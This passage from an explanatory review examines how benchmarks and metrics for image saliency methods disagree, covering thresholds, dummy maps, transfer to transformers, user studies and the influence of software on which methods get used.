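Map A scores higher on precision and map B scores higher on specificity. B-cos, the self-explaining network in this test, produced maps like A, with high precision but specificity close to zero because they contain hardly any negative attribution. No method did well on every score. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet, though even the best average specificity on ResNet-50 was below 0.6, and random attribution gives 0.5.

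### Different questions, different winners

Precision and specificity rank the two invented maps in opposite orders. Neither score is wrong, because precision measures only where the evidence for a class lies, while specificity also takes into account the evidence against it.

The 16 benchmarks differ in the same way. According to the review's overview table, 12 have a binary answer key that marks each part of the picture as important or unimportant. One only requires some parts to matter more than others, and three specify the sign or amount of each part's attribution. In one of these three, the network must determine whether a circle or a square is larger. When the answer is "circle", the circle should get positive attribution and the square negative. Grad-CAM can't produce this map because its final step removes all negative values, but it could still do well on a benchmark that only requires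 finding the relevant object.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* distinguishes the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not some other breed?" The difference matters for scores based on removing pixels. Suppose a network gives the following probabilities for a photograph of a husky.

| Picture | Husky | Malamute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Muzzle removed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
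| Blue eyes removed | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Removing the muzzle or the eyes lowers the husky probability by 0.4 in each case, so a deletion score treats them as equally important. But the eyes matter more for telling a husky from a shih-tzu. The paper proposes scores that track the difference between the classes as pixels are removed. It also separates questions about a single class from questions about a group, such as "Why a dog?". A map that highlights fur texture may help explain why the picture shows a husky and not a shih-tzu, but it may not help explain why it shows a dog and not a cat.

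Benchmarks can rank saliency methods differently because they measure different things. This is no reason to distrust them, as long as users know what each score measures. It is a problem when a ranking depends on a detail unrelated to what the benchmark is meant to measure, such as the colour that fills the removed pixels. A saliency method may also work well on one network and badly on another, so rankings from different networks can differ even if both are right.

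### Twenty metrics for the same maps

Klein and colleagues studied the effect of the metric in LATEC, their benchmark of 17 saliency methods. They used 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 measure robustness (whether a map stays stable when the picture changes slightly) and 3 measure complexity (whether a map is concise). With several networks and kinds of data, including photographs, retinal scans and three-dimensional shapes, this made 7,560 combinations.

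One study ranked saliency methods by several metrics, then checked whether the ranks each method received were closer together than random ranks would be. For three methods related to SHAP, including Expected Gradients, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For others, including occlusion, gradient times input and Score-CAM, the ranks were significantly closer than random ones in only about 27% of cases. An occlusion map could therefore look good or bad depending on the metric used. Most earlier studies had used one or two metrics for each property.

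The metrics disagreed with each other to about the same extent on every type of network and every dataset, so researchers can't avoid the problem by switching to another network. The method that scores best may still differ from one network to another.

The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues suspect that all three are misleading for large pictures. The metrics rate Grad-CAM and its relatives as more complex than methods whose maps consist of scattered bright pixels, although Grad-CAM's maps look more compact. Each metric ignores which pixels are neighbours, so a map with 100 equally bright pixels and the rest black gets the same score whether the bright pixels form one patch or are spread across the picture. Because metrics may share a fault, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

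Researchers often average the scores from several metrics, which hides how much the metrics disagree. Klein and colleagues instead rank the methods separately by each metric, then report the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks. For example, a method that comes 1st on half of the metrics and 17th on the other half has an average rank of 9 and a standard deviation of 8. A method that comes 9th on every metric has the same average but a standard deviation of 0. Users can see from the standard deviation that they need to look at the individual metrics before choosing the first method, but not which metrics to believe.

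### Scores for maps that explain nothing

Another way to check a metric is to apply it to maps that contain no information about the network. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert et al., 2023) compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three dummies. The dummies were random numbers, a Sobel edge drawing, and a bright spot that fades from the middle of the picture towards the edges. The tests used 2,000 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

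A good faithfulness metric should rank all three dummies near the bottom. None of the six metrics in the study did so for every network and dataset. Pixel flipping gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. Another metric measures how steadily the class probability rises as the tester adds pixels in order of importance. It ranked the bright spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

The bright spot's good results may be partly deserved, for the same reason that always pointing at the centre worked fairly well in the pointing game. That reason doesn't apply to the random map, which may do well because black dots scattered over a photograph disrupt a network's predictions more than a black patch of the same total size. This would fit a remark by Stassin and colleagues that gradient methods, whose maps consist of scattered bright pixels, usually outperform other methods on these metrics.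 Part of their advantage may therefore come from how the blacked-out pixels are arranged.

The dummies also exposed problems with other kinds of metrics. The random map did well on the weight randomisation test because it was different every time, much like the invented program that turns a network's weights into noise. The bright spot came first on two robustness metrics. This is correct, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable, but it shows that stability has no value on its own. A third robustness metric ranked the edge drawing among the best, even though small changes to a picture can create new edges. Stassin and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the metric's purpose.

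They then repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random filling for the removed pixels. To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Twelve kinds of map make 66 pairs. If two rankings put 60 pairs in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, τ is 54/66, or about 0.82. For pixel flipping, τ was sometimes below 0.2 when the filling changed but the maps, pictures and network stayed the same. In those cases, at least 27 of the 66 pairs switched order. Picard and colleagues later found a similar effect for deletion scores.

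Selectivity, a metric that removes square patches instead of single pixels, was much more consistent, with τ above 0.85 for every pair of fillings. But it also gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50, so a metric can be reliable across fillings without being valid.

### Thresholds and lesion sizes

Intersection over union has a similar problem. The tester keeps only the pixels that score above a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which map scores higher. Suppose an object has four pixels. One map scores them 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and another scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0. Both maps score every other pixel 0. At a threshold of 0.3, the first map covers the whole object and gets 1, while the second gets 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, the first map gets 0.25 and the second still gets 0.75.

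Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found the same kind of reversal with 500 photographs of skin lesions. A ResNet-18 had learned to separate melanomas from other lesions, and Aksoy compared the maps of seven methods with outlines of the lesions. The table shows the intersection over union for five of the methods. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the picture.

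| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

As the threshold rises, LIME moves from fourth place to second and then to first, although its score never changes. The constant score suggests LIME's maps had only two values, so every threshold selected the same patches. The other maps shrank as the threshold rose.

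Aksoy's figure of more than 200 percentage points comes from comparing a method's score at one threshold with its score over all thresholds. It therefore measures a change in score, although Aksoy describes it as a change in rankings. The largest swing, 235.6 points, was for plain Integrated Gradients, which came last at all three thresholds. LIME's rise is better evidence that the threshold can determine which method comes first.

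Aksoy computes the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve, which prevents researchers from picking a threshold that favours their own method. By this measure, XRAI comes first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. Giving every threshold the same weight is still a choice. Someone who looks only at the brightest spots on a map would care more about the high thresholds.

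Even with this score, the ranking depends on which pictures are used. A version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred picture came second on small lesions and sixth on large ones. Its score was 0.096 on both, but most other methods scored higher on the large ones. Grad-CAM, for example, went from 0.046 to 0.171. Grad-CAM would therefore rank higher on a dataset with more large lesions.

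All of these scores measure overlap with the lesion, so they have the same weakness as other localisation tests. The network detected only 60% of the melanomas, and nobody checked whether it relied on the lesion or on the surrounding skin. The study is good evidence that thresholds and lesion sizes affect rankings, but it does little to show that XRAI is the most faithful method.

### From one picture to the next

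Even if a method has the best average score, it may not be the best choice for a particular picture. Fresz and colleagues tested this by treating each mosaic as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, then measuring how far the judges agree. They used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

α is 1 when every mosaic gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are no more alike than random ones. If the rankings disagree a quarter as much as they would by chance, α is 0.75.

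For precision on ResNet-50, α was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. On VGG11, it was always below 0.6. The ranking was therefore more consistent for classes that are easy to tell apart, and more consistent on ResNet-50 than on VGG11. The top-ranked method also changed between datasets.

The average ranking can still be useful when α is low. The ImageNet test used 10,000 mosaics, and an average over that many can be stable even if single mosaics give very different rankings. But people usually consult a saliency map to understand one picture, such as a patient's scan. The lower α is, the less an average ranking helps them decide which map to trust for that picture.

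Fresz and colleagues also found that the same mosaics generally weren't difficult for every method. The main exception was a set of mosaics with two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, where Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP tended to do badly on the same pictures. When a network can't tell two breeds apart, even a faithful map may highlight both dogs. Fresz and colleagues therefore advise testers to look at the network's accuracy together with the saliency scores.

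### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most benchmarks for saliency methods use convolutional networks, although many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saliency methods on eight networks. ResNet-50 was the only plain convolutional network, and the others were transformers or hybrids. The study used the same 1,000 photographs and metric settings throughout.

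The pointing game measured localisation using a box around each object. A stricter score measured the share of the map's attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. The table shows both scores for Grad-CAM and VarGrad on four of the networks.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
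| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35 for the pointing game, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. A researcher who chose Grad-CAM because of its results on ResNet-50 would get worse localisation on EfficientViT-B2 than by pointing at random, which scores about 0.6 with these boxes.

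Grad-CAM probably does work less well on EfficientViT-B2, because it did badly on both scores. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the fall to EfficientViT's kind of attention, which needs less computation and mixes information from the whole picture into every position. They found that the model's last feature maps varied much less from place to place than those of Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows. Grad-CAM relies on that variation to find the object.

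The perfect score on Swin-B, by contrast, mostly shows how easy the pointing game is. The boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, so a map only has to peak near the middle to score a hit. When exact outlines replace the boxes, the same maps put only 51% of their attribution on the object. No combination of method and network exceeded 60% on this score, and VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The two scores also measure slightly different things, since the pointing game ignores everything except a map's highest point.

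Robustness results also changed on transformers. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ was one of the most stable methods, with an average sensitivity to small changes of 0.19. On ViT-B/16, this rose to 17.18. Grad-CAM++ divides by a number that can come close to zero in a transformer, which makes the result enormous. In a repeat with 100 pictures, the average was 18.1 but the median was 2.0, so a few pictures accounted for most of the average. Judged by the median, Grad-CAM++ would still be unstable, but much less so.

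Another of their metrics, faithfulness correlation, measures whether hiding random sets of pixels lowers the output more when those pixels have higher attributions. A statistical test over the eight networks gave no evidence that any method did consistently better than another on this metric (p = 0.57), but the same test showed clear differences between the methods on the pointing game and on robustness.

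Nishankar and colleagues conclude that faithfulness correlation behaves like noise in its standard setup. They point out that the methods' averages all lie between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.23. But an average over 1,000 pictures would have a standard error of only about 0.007, so some of the differences between averages are probably real. The statistical test shows only that no ranking holds across the networks. This could happen because the metric measures nothing useful or because the most faithful method differs from one network to another.

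The study can't show which feature of a network changes the ranking. Its eight networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so an apparent effect of architecture may be partly due to size.

### Do better scores mean more useful maps?

Even a reliable and valid measure of faithfulness may not predict whether a map helps anyone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) describe their experiment in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* as the first user study of how well attribution maps help people classify ImageNet photographs and dog breeds. Some pictures were natural, and others were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network.

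Overall, the maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, teams of people and AI that used the maps did worse than the AI alone. The maps' automatic scores also correlated poorly with the teams' performance.

The comparison with the AI alone doesn't show that the maps caused the damage, because people who know little about dogs might overrule a correct answer with or without a map. The comparison with training pictures is fairer, since people make the decision in both cases. One possible reason for the result is that a map shows where the evidence is but not whether it is good. A map may correctly show that a network chose a breed because of the dog's ears, but someone who doesn't know what that breed's ears look like can't tell whether the network is right. A photograph of another dog of that breed at least lets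 them compare the ears.

The poor correlation is therefore a reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as proof that a map is useful, but it doesn't show that the score fails to measure faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues urge researchers to test saliency methods on the tasks people will use them for, and to rethink the existing metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would check faithfulness first, because people may find a map convincing even if it misrepresents the model. A method meant to help people understand a model needs both a faithfulness test and a user study. An engineer who uses maps only to choose which parts of a picture to remove in a follow-up experiment may need the user study less.

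User studies also have validity problems, especially if they ask for opinions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire about a picture of a bullmastiff. Participants who don't know the breed may prefer a map that highlights typical dog features to one that highlights what distinguishes bullmastiffs. They also warn that results are hard to reproduce because each study has different participants. Nguyen and colleagues avoided relying on opinions by measuring how well people performed.

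### How many papers test explanations on people?

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to count how often papers on explainable AI include such tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people. That is 0.7% of the total. (Some news reports, such as Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, give the number as 126.)

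The true share is probably higher, because the search could easily miss papers. It matched "user" or "human" followed by words such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" would count as having no human evaluation. So would a paper that describes its experiment with people only in the main text. The total also covers all of explainable AI, including papers that apply an existing method to new data, so 0.7% isn't an estimate for saliency methods.

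Suh and colleagues respond that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a human evaluation. But they also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had tested explanations with users. That survey covered a more selective group of papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both suggest that most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people, but the exact share is uncertain.

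Some of the 128 papers that ran a human evaluation provide little evidence. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students to evaluate explanations meant for doctors or pilots. Many asked only whether participants found the result explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

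## Have benchmarks changed which methods are built and used?

Benchmarks have changed how researchers test and present new saliency methods, but there is much less evidence that they have changed which methods people use. In image recognition, a benchmark reshaped the field within a few years, partly because of how its organisers ran it.

### How a contest drove image recognition

The statistician David Donoho describes a "common task framework" in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). Organisers publish training data, competitors work on the same prediction task, and a referee scores every entry on test data that the competitors can't see. Donoho credits this arrangement with much of the success of machine learning.

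Entrants in the ImageNet contest knew the labels of the training photographs but not those of the test photographs. They sent in predictions of the test labels, and the organisers computed the error rate. The winning error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to just over 2% in 2017. A convolutional network won by almost ten percentage points in 2012, so nobody had to argue about whether it was better. Within two years, nearly all entrants had switched to this kind of network.

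The organisers limited each team to two submissions a week to protect the hidden labels. Each score gives a little information about those labels, so a team that submits often enough can choose settings that suit only the test photographs. In 2015 the organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had submitted predictions at least 200 times in under six months, through about 30 accounts. They told the team not to take part for a year.

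Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticize this model in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They object that researchers treat a few datasets as measures of general ability, which they argue no limited collection of pictures or texts can be. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of which datasets machine learning papers use, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that research had become more concentrated on a few datasets, and that twelve institutions had produced the datasets behind more than half of the uses they counted. A shared contest can therefore speed up progress on one task while drawing attention away from others.

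### What saliency research has instead

Saliency research has met few of the conditions that made the ImageNet contest influential.

| ImageNet contest | Tests of saliency methods on images |
|---|---|
| One dataset for everyone | At least 16 ground-truth benchmarks, most with their own pictures |
| One question: which label is right? | Several questions, such as where the evidence is or how much each part contributes |
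| Hidden answers | Answer keys that are public or that users make themselves |
| Organisers compute the scores | Researchers usually score their own methods |
| One public ranking | A separate ranking in each paper |

According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, 11 of the 16 benchmarks they reviewed work only with the images their designers supply. The other five let people build a test from their own images, mostly by arranging them in mosaics. This helps a hospital that wants to test a method on its own scans, but each hospital that does so will have a different test.

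Even benchmarks that use nearly the same metric are hard to compare, because they give it different names. Six of the 16 papers measure the share of a map's attribution that falls in the right region. Arras and colleagues call this relevance mass accuracy, Arias-Duart and colleagues call it Focus, and Zhou and colleagues call it Attr%. Anyone who searches for one name will miss results published under the others.

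A contest like ImageNet would also be harder to run for saliency methods. The correct saliency map depends on the classifier as well as the image, whereas the correct label for a photograph of a cow is "cow" whichever classifier is used. The organisers would have to supply trained networks whose behaviour the entrants don't know.

Casper and colleagues ran a contest like this in 2024. They planted faults in an ImageNet classifier, kept four secret, and invited people to find them with any interpretability tool. The contest showed that organisers can keep an answer key for explanations secret, but it didn't rank saliency methods. Agarwal and colleagues released OpenXAI in 2022 with public leaderboards for explanation methods, but it uses tabular data, not images.

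The criticisms of ImageNet apply only partly to saliency research. No single benchmark for saliency methods dominates enough to narrow the field, but people can still mistake a high score on images of drawn birds or coloured spheres for proof that a method is faithful in general.

### A test that became routine

The randomisation tests of 2018 have had the most visible effect on new papers. They take little compute and need no special data. *CAMERAS* (2021), which presents a method related to Grad-CAM, for example, has "sanity preserving" in its full title.

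*SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that makes two maps. One shows how much the class probability falls when a region is removed, and the other shows how much of it remains when only that region is kept. In a picture of a gull, the lower wing was necessary and the head was sufficient. The introduction lists a sanity check among the evidence that these maps are more faithful, but passing a sanity check can't establish that.

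Trędowicz and colleagues ran the test on SEAMS because its masks can look like edge drawings, the 2018 team's concern. They set every network parameter to a new random value, recomputed the masks for 100 photographs, and compared them with the original masks. The table shows the result with two other comparisons from the same paper.

| Masks compared | Correlation | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
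| Same trained network, different random starts | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Two trained networks of different designs | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Trained network and fully random network | 0.28 | 0.04 |

SEAMS passes because its masks changed far more than they do between repeated runs on the same network. But the correlation with a random network is about as high as the correlation between two trained ones. The 0.28 is hard to judge without the other rows, which make the result much more informative than a pass alone.

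None of this proves that the 2018 tests changed how people design methods. A researcher whose new method fails will probably fix it or abandon it, and neither decision leaves a record. When a paper reports that its method passed, readers can't tell whether the designers changed anything because of the test.

The results have also been misreported. Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, write that Grad-CAM maps stayed very similar after the 2018 team randomised all layers. But that team reported that Grad-CAM passed, and the description fits Guided Grad-CAM better. Someone who relied on this summary could reject Grad-CAM because of another method's failure.

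### Networks designed to have faithful maps

Some researchers have changed the network instead of the saliency method. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced CoDA networks in 2021 and B-cos networks in 2022. Both compute a class score as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the picture. Multiplying each pixel by its weight then gives a map whose values add up exactly to the score.

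Adding up exactly isn't enough to make a map useful. An ordinary ReLU network without constants can also be written as a weighted sum for any given picture, yet its map may look like noise. B-cos networks therefore put pressure on the weights during training. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w·x)

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the weights point in the direction of the input. Suppose x also has length 1 and B is 2. If the weights match the input perfectly, the output is 1, as it would be for an ordinary unit. If the cosine is 0.5, an ordinary unit gives 0.5 and a B-cos unit gives only 0.25. To produce high outputs, training has to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in the pictures, and these patterns then become visible in the maps.

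The team behind CoDA and B-cos supported both designs with localisation scores on mosaics. This is the best example of a test and a network design developing together, but it is unclear which influenced the other. The mosaic test, called the grid pointing game, first appeared in the CoDA paper, so the team can't have built CoDA in response to an outside benchmark. The team already had the test when it developed B-cos, but could have pursued the idea without the test.

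Other benchmark designers have largely ignored such networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues counted 121 uses of post hoc methods in the 16 benchmarks and only five uses of models designed to be understandable. They find this unsurprising and consider it unnecessary to test the explanations of a model that is transparent by definition. But a designer's claim that a model is transparent also needs checking, and the FunnyBirds and mosaic tests show that this can be done.

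### Benchmarks that arrived with a method

Tjoa and Guan published a benchmark together with a method built for it. Each picture in the benchmark shows one of nine kinds of drawn cell, or no cell, on one of three kinds of background. The answer key gives each pixel a value of 0 for the background, 0.4 for the body of the cell, or 0.9 for a feature that distinguishes that kind of cell, such as a bar across the middle.

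Their method, mabCAM, adds a branch to a small classifier and trains it to reproduce this key:

total loss = error on the class + 5 × error on the map

The branch learns to mark the right parts of the cell, as an image segmentation network does. The eight other methods in the comparison explained ordinary networks and had no such training. mabCAM's advantage also has little to do with faithfulness. The branch could learn to draw the bar even if the classifier recognised the cell by its colour, so a good score would not show that the classifier uses the bar.

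The scoring also favours maps with three clear levels. Tjoa and Guan divide each map by its largest absolute value and sort the pixels into bands, using a series of thresholds. If one pixel of the bar scores 10 and the rest score 2, the division reduces the rest to 0.2. Even the lowest threshold for a distinguishing feature is about 0.23, so most of the bar counts as wrong although the map marks all of it. Tjoa and Guan also tried clipping very large scores first, which would solve the problem in this example.

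The benchmark's key is designed to match human intuition, and a difference between what matters to the network and what people find relevant counts as a problem. By that standard, a faithful map would fail if the network relied on features people find irrelevant. The benchmark can show whether maps look the way people expect, but mabCAM's training makes it a poor test of whether they explain a network.

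Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) also published a benchmark and a method together, in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. They study semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Eight years after the randomisation tests, they write that people almost always judge saliency maps for this task by how convincing they look.

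Their main test hides the highest-scoring 20% of an object's pixels and records the fall in the network's average confidence about that object. Their method combines two maps. G comes from gradients, and R comes from hiding the squares of a grid one at a time and recording the fall in the same confidence:

combined score = 0.65 × G × (1 + 0.35 × R) + 0.35 × R

A pixel with G = 0.8 and R = 0.8 gets about 0.95. With G = 0.8 and R = 0 it gets 0.52, and with G = 0 and R = 0.8 it gets 0.28. The method therefore favours pixels where the two maps agree.

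The combined map beat the stronger of the two gradient methods on the main test in all 17 runs, but R alone scored even higher. Maps did better the more they depended on hiding parts of the picture, which is also how the test works. This makes the win over gradients unsurprising, but it doesn't make the test wrong, since the effect of hiding something is real evidence about a network. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that R alone is more faithful by their measure, but recommend the combination because it is more stable.

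They also measured insertion, and a coarser gradient method scored best on it. They decided not to rank methods by insertion alone because it tends to favour broad maps. That objection is fair, but the winner still depended on the choice of metric.

### One metric, two kinds of picture

Relevance mass accuracy shows that a score can lose its justification on new data. Arras and colleagues introduced it for CLEVR-XAI, where the plain background can't help answer a question, but they consider tests based on object location unreliable for ImageNet photographs, where a network may use the scenery.

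In June 2026, Murphy and Shrestha used the same score to test Reveal-IG on ImageNet photographs, using object outlines from ImageNet-S. The table shows some of their results. Integrated Decision Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that gives more weight to the part of the path where the class score changes quickly.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.61 | 0.54 |
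| Reveal-IG | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Murphy and Shrestha rightly describe the score as a measure of how well a map aligns with the foreground object, and they keep it separate from their faithfulness tests. But in their table they still treat a higher value as better, even though a higher value doesn't mean a better explanation if the network relies on the background.

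The numbers also aren't comparable with those from CLEVR-XAI, because the two teams combine the colour channels differently. For a pixel with red, green and blue scores of 3, −2 and −1, Murphy and Shrestha add the scores and get 0, so the pixel contributes nothing. The combination that worked best in CLEVR-XAI adds the squares of the scores and gets 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.

Software makes it easy to move a score this way. Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, offers relevance mass accuracy as a function that accepts any map and any mask. The function can't check whether the network ignores everything outside the mask. A researcher could check this by removing the objects and running the classifier on the backgrounds alone, as Yang and Kim did for their pasted objects. If accuracy fell to chance, mass accuracy would be better justified on those photographs too.

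### Who chooses the settings and the scores

Researchers often test methods that their own group invented, as Samek did with LRP in CLEVR-XAI. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where he works, quotes him as "extremely happy" that LRP was among the best methods. The result mattered to him, but that doesn't show it was wrong. Kim and colleagues, who had no part in inventing LRP, also found that one version of it handled one of their complex rules when every other method failed.

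Inventors have the subtler advantage of knowing which settings to try. LRP did very poorly in CLEVR-XAI when the team used the ε-rule in every layer, and a group that knew LRP less well might have tested only that version. Outsiders may therefore underrate what a method can do, though inventors may get better results than ordinary users will.

Arras and colleagues tried many settings for rival methods. For SmoothGrad, they listed five noise levels, four numbers of noisy copies and four versions of the formula, or 80 possible combinations. They point out that machine learning researchers usually tune on one set of data and report results on another, rather than reporting the best result on the same questions they used for tuning.

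In this case, the missing second set probably made little difference to the ranking. When a researcher picks the best of many settings, the winner may owe part of its score to luck, but luck matters less with more data. LRP's mass accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.17 from question to question. The network answered about 39,000 simple questions correctly, so chance affects the average by only about

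0.17 / √39,000 ≈ 0.001

The true figure is somewhat larger because several questions share each picture, but LRP led Integrated Gradients by 0.14. Arras and colleagues also applied the chosen settings to the complex questions, and LRP stayed ahead when they used the more selective masks.

Ordinary users have no correct answers to tune settings against, so a comparison would be fairer for them if researchers chose the settings on one benchmark and tested them on another with different pictures and a different network.

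The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of settings. Murphy and Shrestha score their method, Reveal-IG, by subtracting deletion scores from insertion scores, with and without regard to the signs of the attributions. When they rank pixels by the size of their attributions and ignore the signs, Reveal-IG gets 0.196 on ResNet-50, slightly behind a rival's 0.199. When they count only positive attributions, it gets 0.234 and the best rival gets 0.104. Reporting only the second result would have made Reveal-IG look more than twice as good as any rival. Murphy and Shrestha report both and say that their method's main advantage is in the signs.

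In one test of SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and measured how much of the class probability remained. On one vision transformer, 74.2% remained with SEAMS, compared with 56.4% with the next best method, but the test measures almost exactly what SEAMS was built to do.

Trędowicz and colleagues designed their method around a goal that the test also measures, but they didn't use the highest-scoring setting for their main comparison. On 100 photographs, the method scored 79.6% after 50 rounds of optimisation and 73.1% after 500. The longer search leaves a smaller mask, so fewer pixels have a meaningful rank when the test keeps a fixed 10%. They chose 500 rounds because this roughly matched the computation of a similar method.

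Researchers also have more reason to introduce a benchmark than to use an existing one, because a new benchmark can be a paper by itself, while repeating an existing test usually adds one row to a table. This may explain why most of the 16 benchmark papers didn't review the earlier ones, although a lack of shared terms would have the same effect.

### What decides which methods people use?

Most people who need a saliency map use someone else's code. Captum, a library that Facebook released for PyTorch in 2019, lets them compute many kinds of map with a few lines of code. Its methods include guided backpropagation and Deconvnet. Users can switch methods by changing a name, whether or not the new method did well in tests.

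Availability also affects which methods researchers test. Tjoa and Guan chose eight methods from Captum and left out Integrated Gradients because it was slow with their ResNet. Xuan and colleagues compared SUNY with seven methods that they describe as popular, using official or publicly available code. Both choices are practical, but they mean that well-known methods with good software get tested repeatedly and a better method that lacks such software may never be included.

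Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are the methods tested most often across the 16 benchmarks. Both were well known before most of the benchmarks existed. Researchers therefore chose which methods to test partly by popularity, which makes it hard to tell whether the test results also affected popularity.

Speed is another practical reason to prefer an older method. In a comparison by Trędowicz and colleagues, SEAMS took 49.4 seconds per picture in its main setting and Integrated Gradients took 1.2 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 pictures would take about 137 hours with SEAMS and a little over three hours with Integrated Gradients. Murphy and Shrestha report about 1.1 seconds for Reveal-IG and 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients. The difference matters to someone who wants to search a whole dataset for shortcuts, though it may not matter to a user who needs one map for a report.

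Evaluation toolkits could make testing saliency maps as convenient as computing them. Quantus collects more than 30 metrics, including randomisation tests, removal tests and localisation scores. It saves users much of the programming, but they still have to decide which metrics suit their question. Having so many metrics also makes it easier to report only the favourable results.

In medical imaging, van der Velden and colleagues (2022) surveyed research on explainable deep learning and found that visual explanations of already trained networks, such as CAM and Grad-CAM, were common. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 randomisation tests, but it was also easy to compute, available in software and well known before then, so its popularity could reflect test results, convenience or habit.

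Methods that are convenient but did badly on the tests, or the reverse, would be more revealing. Guided backpropagation is easy to run and clearly failed the randomisation tests. Researchers could count its use in applied papers before and after 2018, leaving out papers that include it only as a baseline, and compare the trend with that of an equally convenient method that passed. This would help them estimate whether the failure put people off. Without such a comparison, the evidence that convenience affects the choice of method is much stronger than the evidence that benchmark results do.

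Research on the internal workings of language models has adopted some of the same controls. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared such features with those from a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that features from random and trained models got similar automated scores for how understandable they were, so a high score alone can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Mueller and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark with shared tasks and models, and public leaderboards. One part of it tests how well methods locate the variables a model uses to solve a task. On that test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's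 individual neurons.

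## What goes wrong when a method is chosen without validation?

People who use saliency methods at work often find that two methods contradict each other, and few have a tested way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), all from American technology and finance companies and all with jobs that include explaining models to customers and managers. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree.

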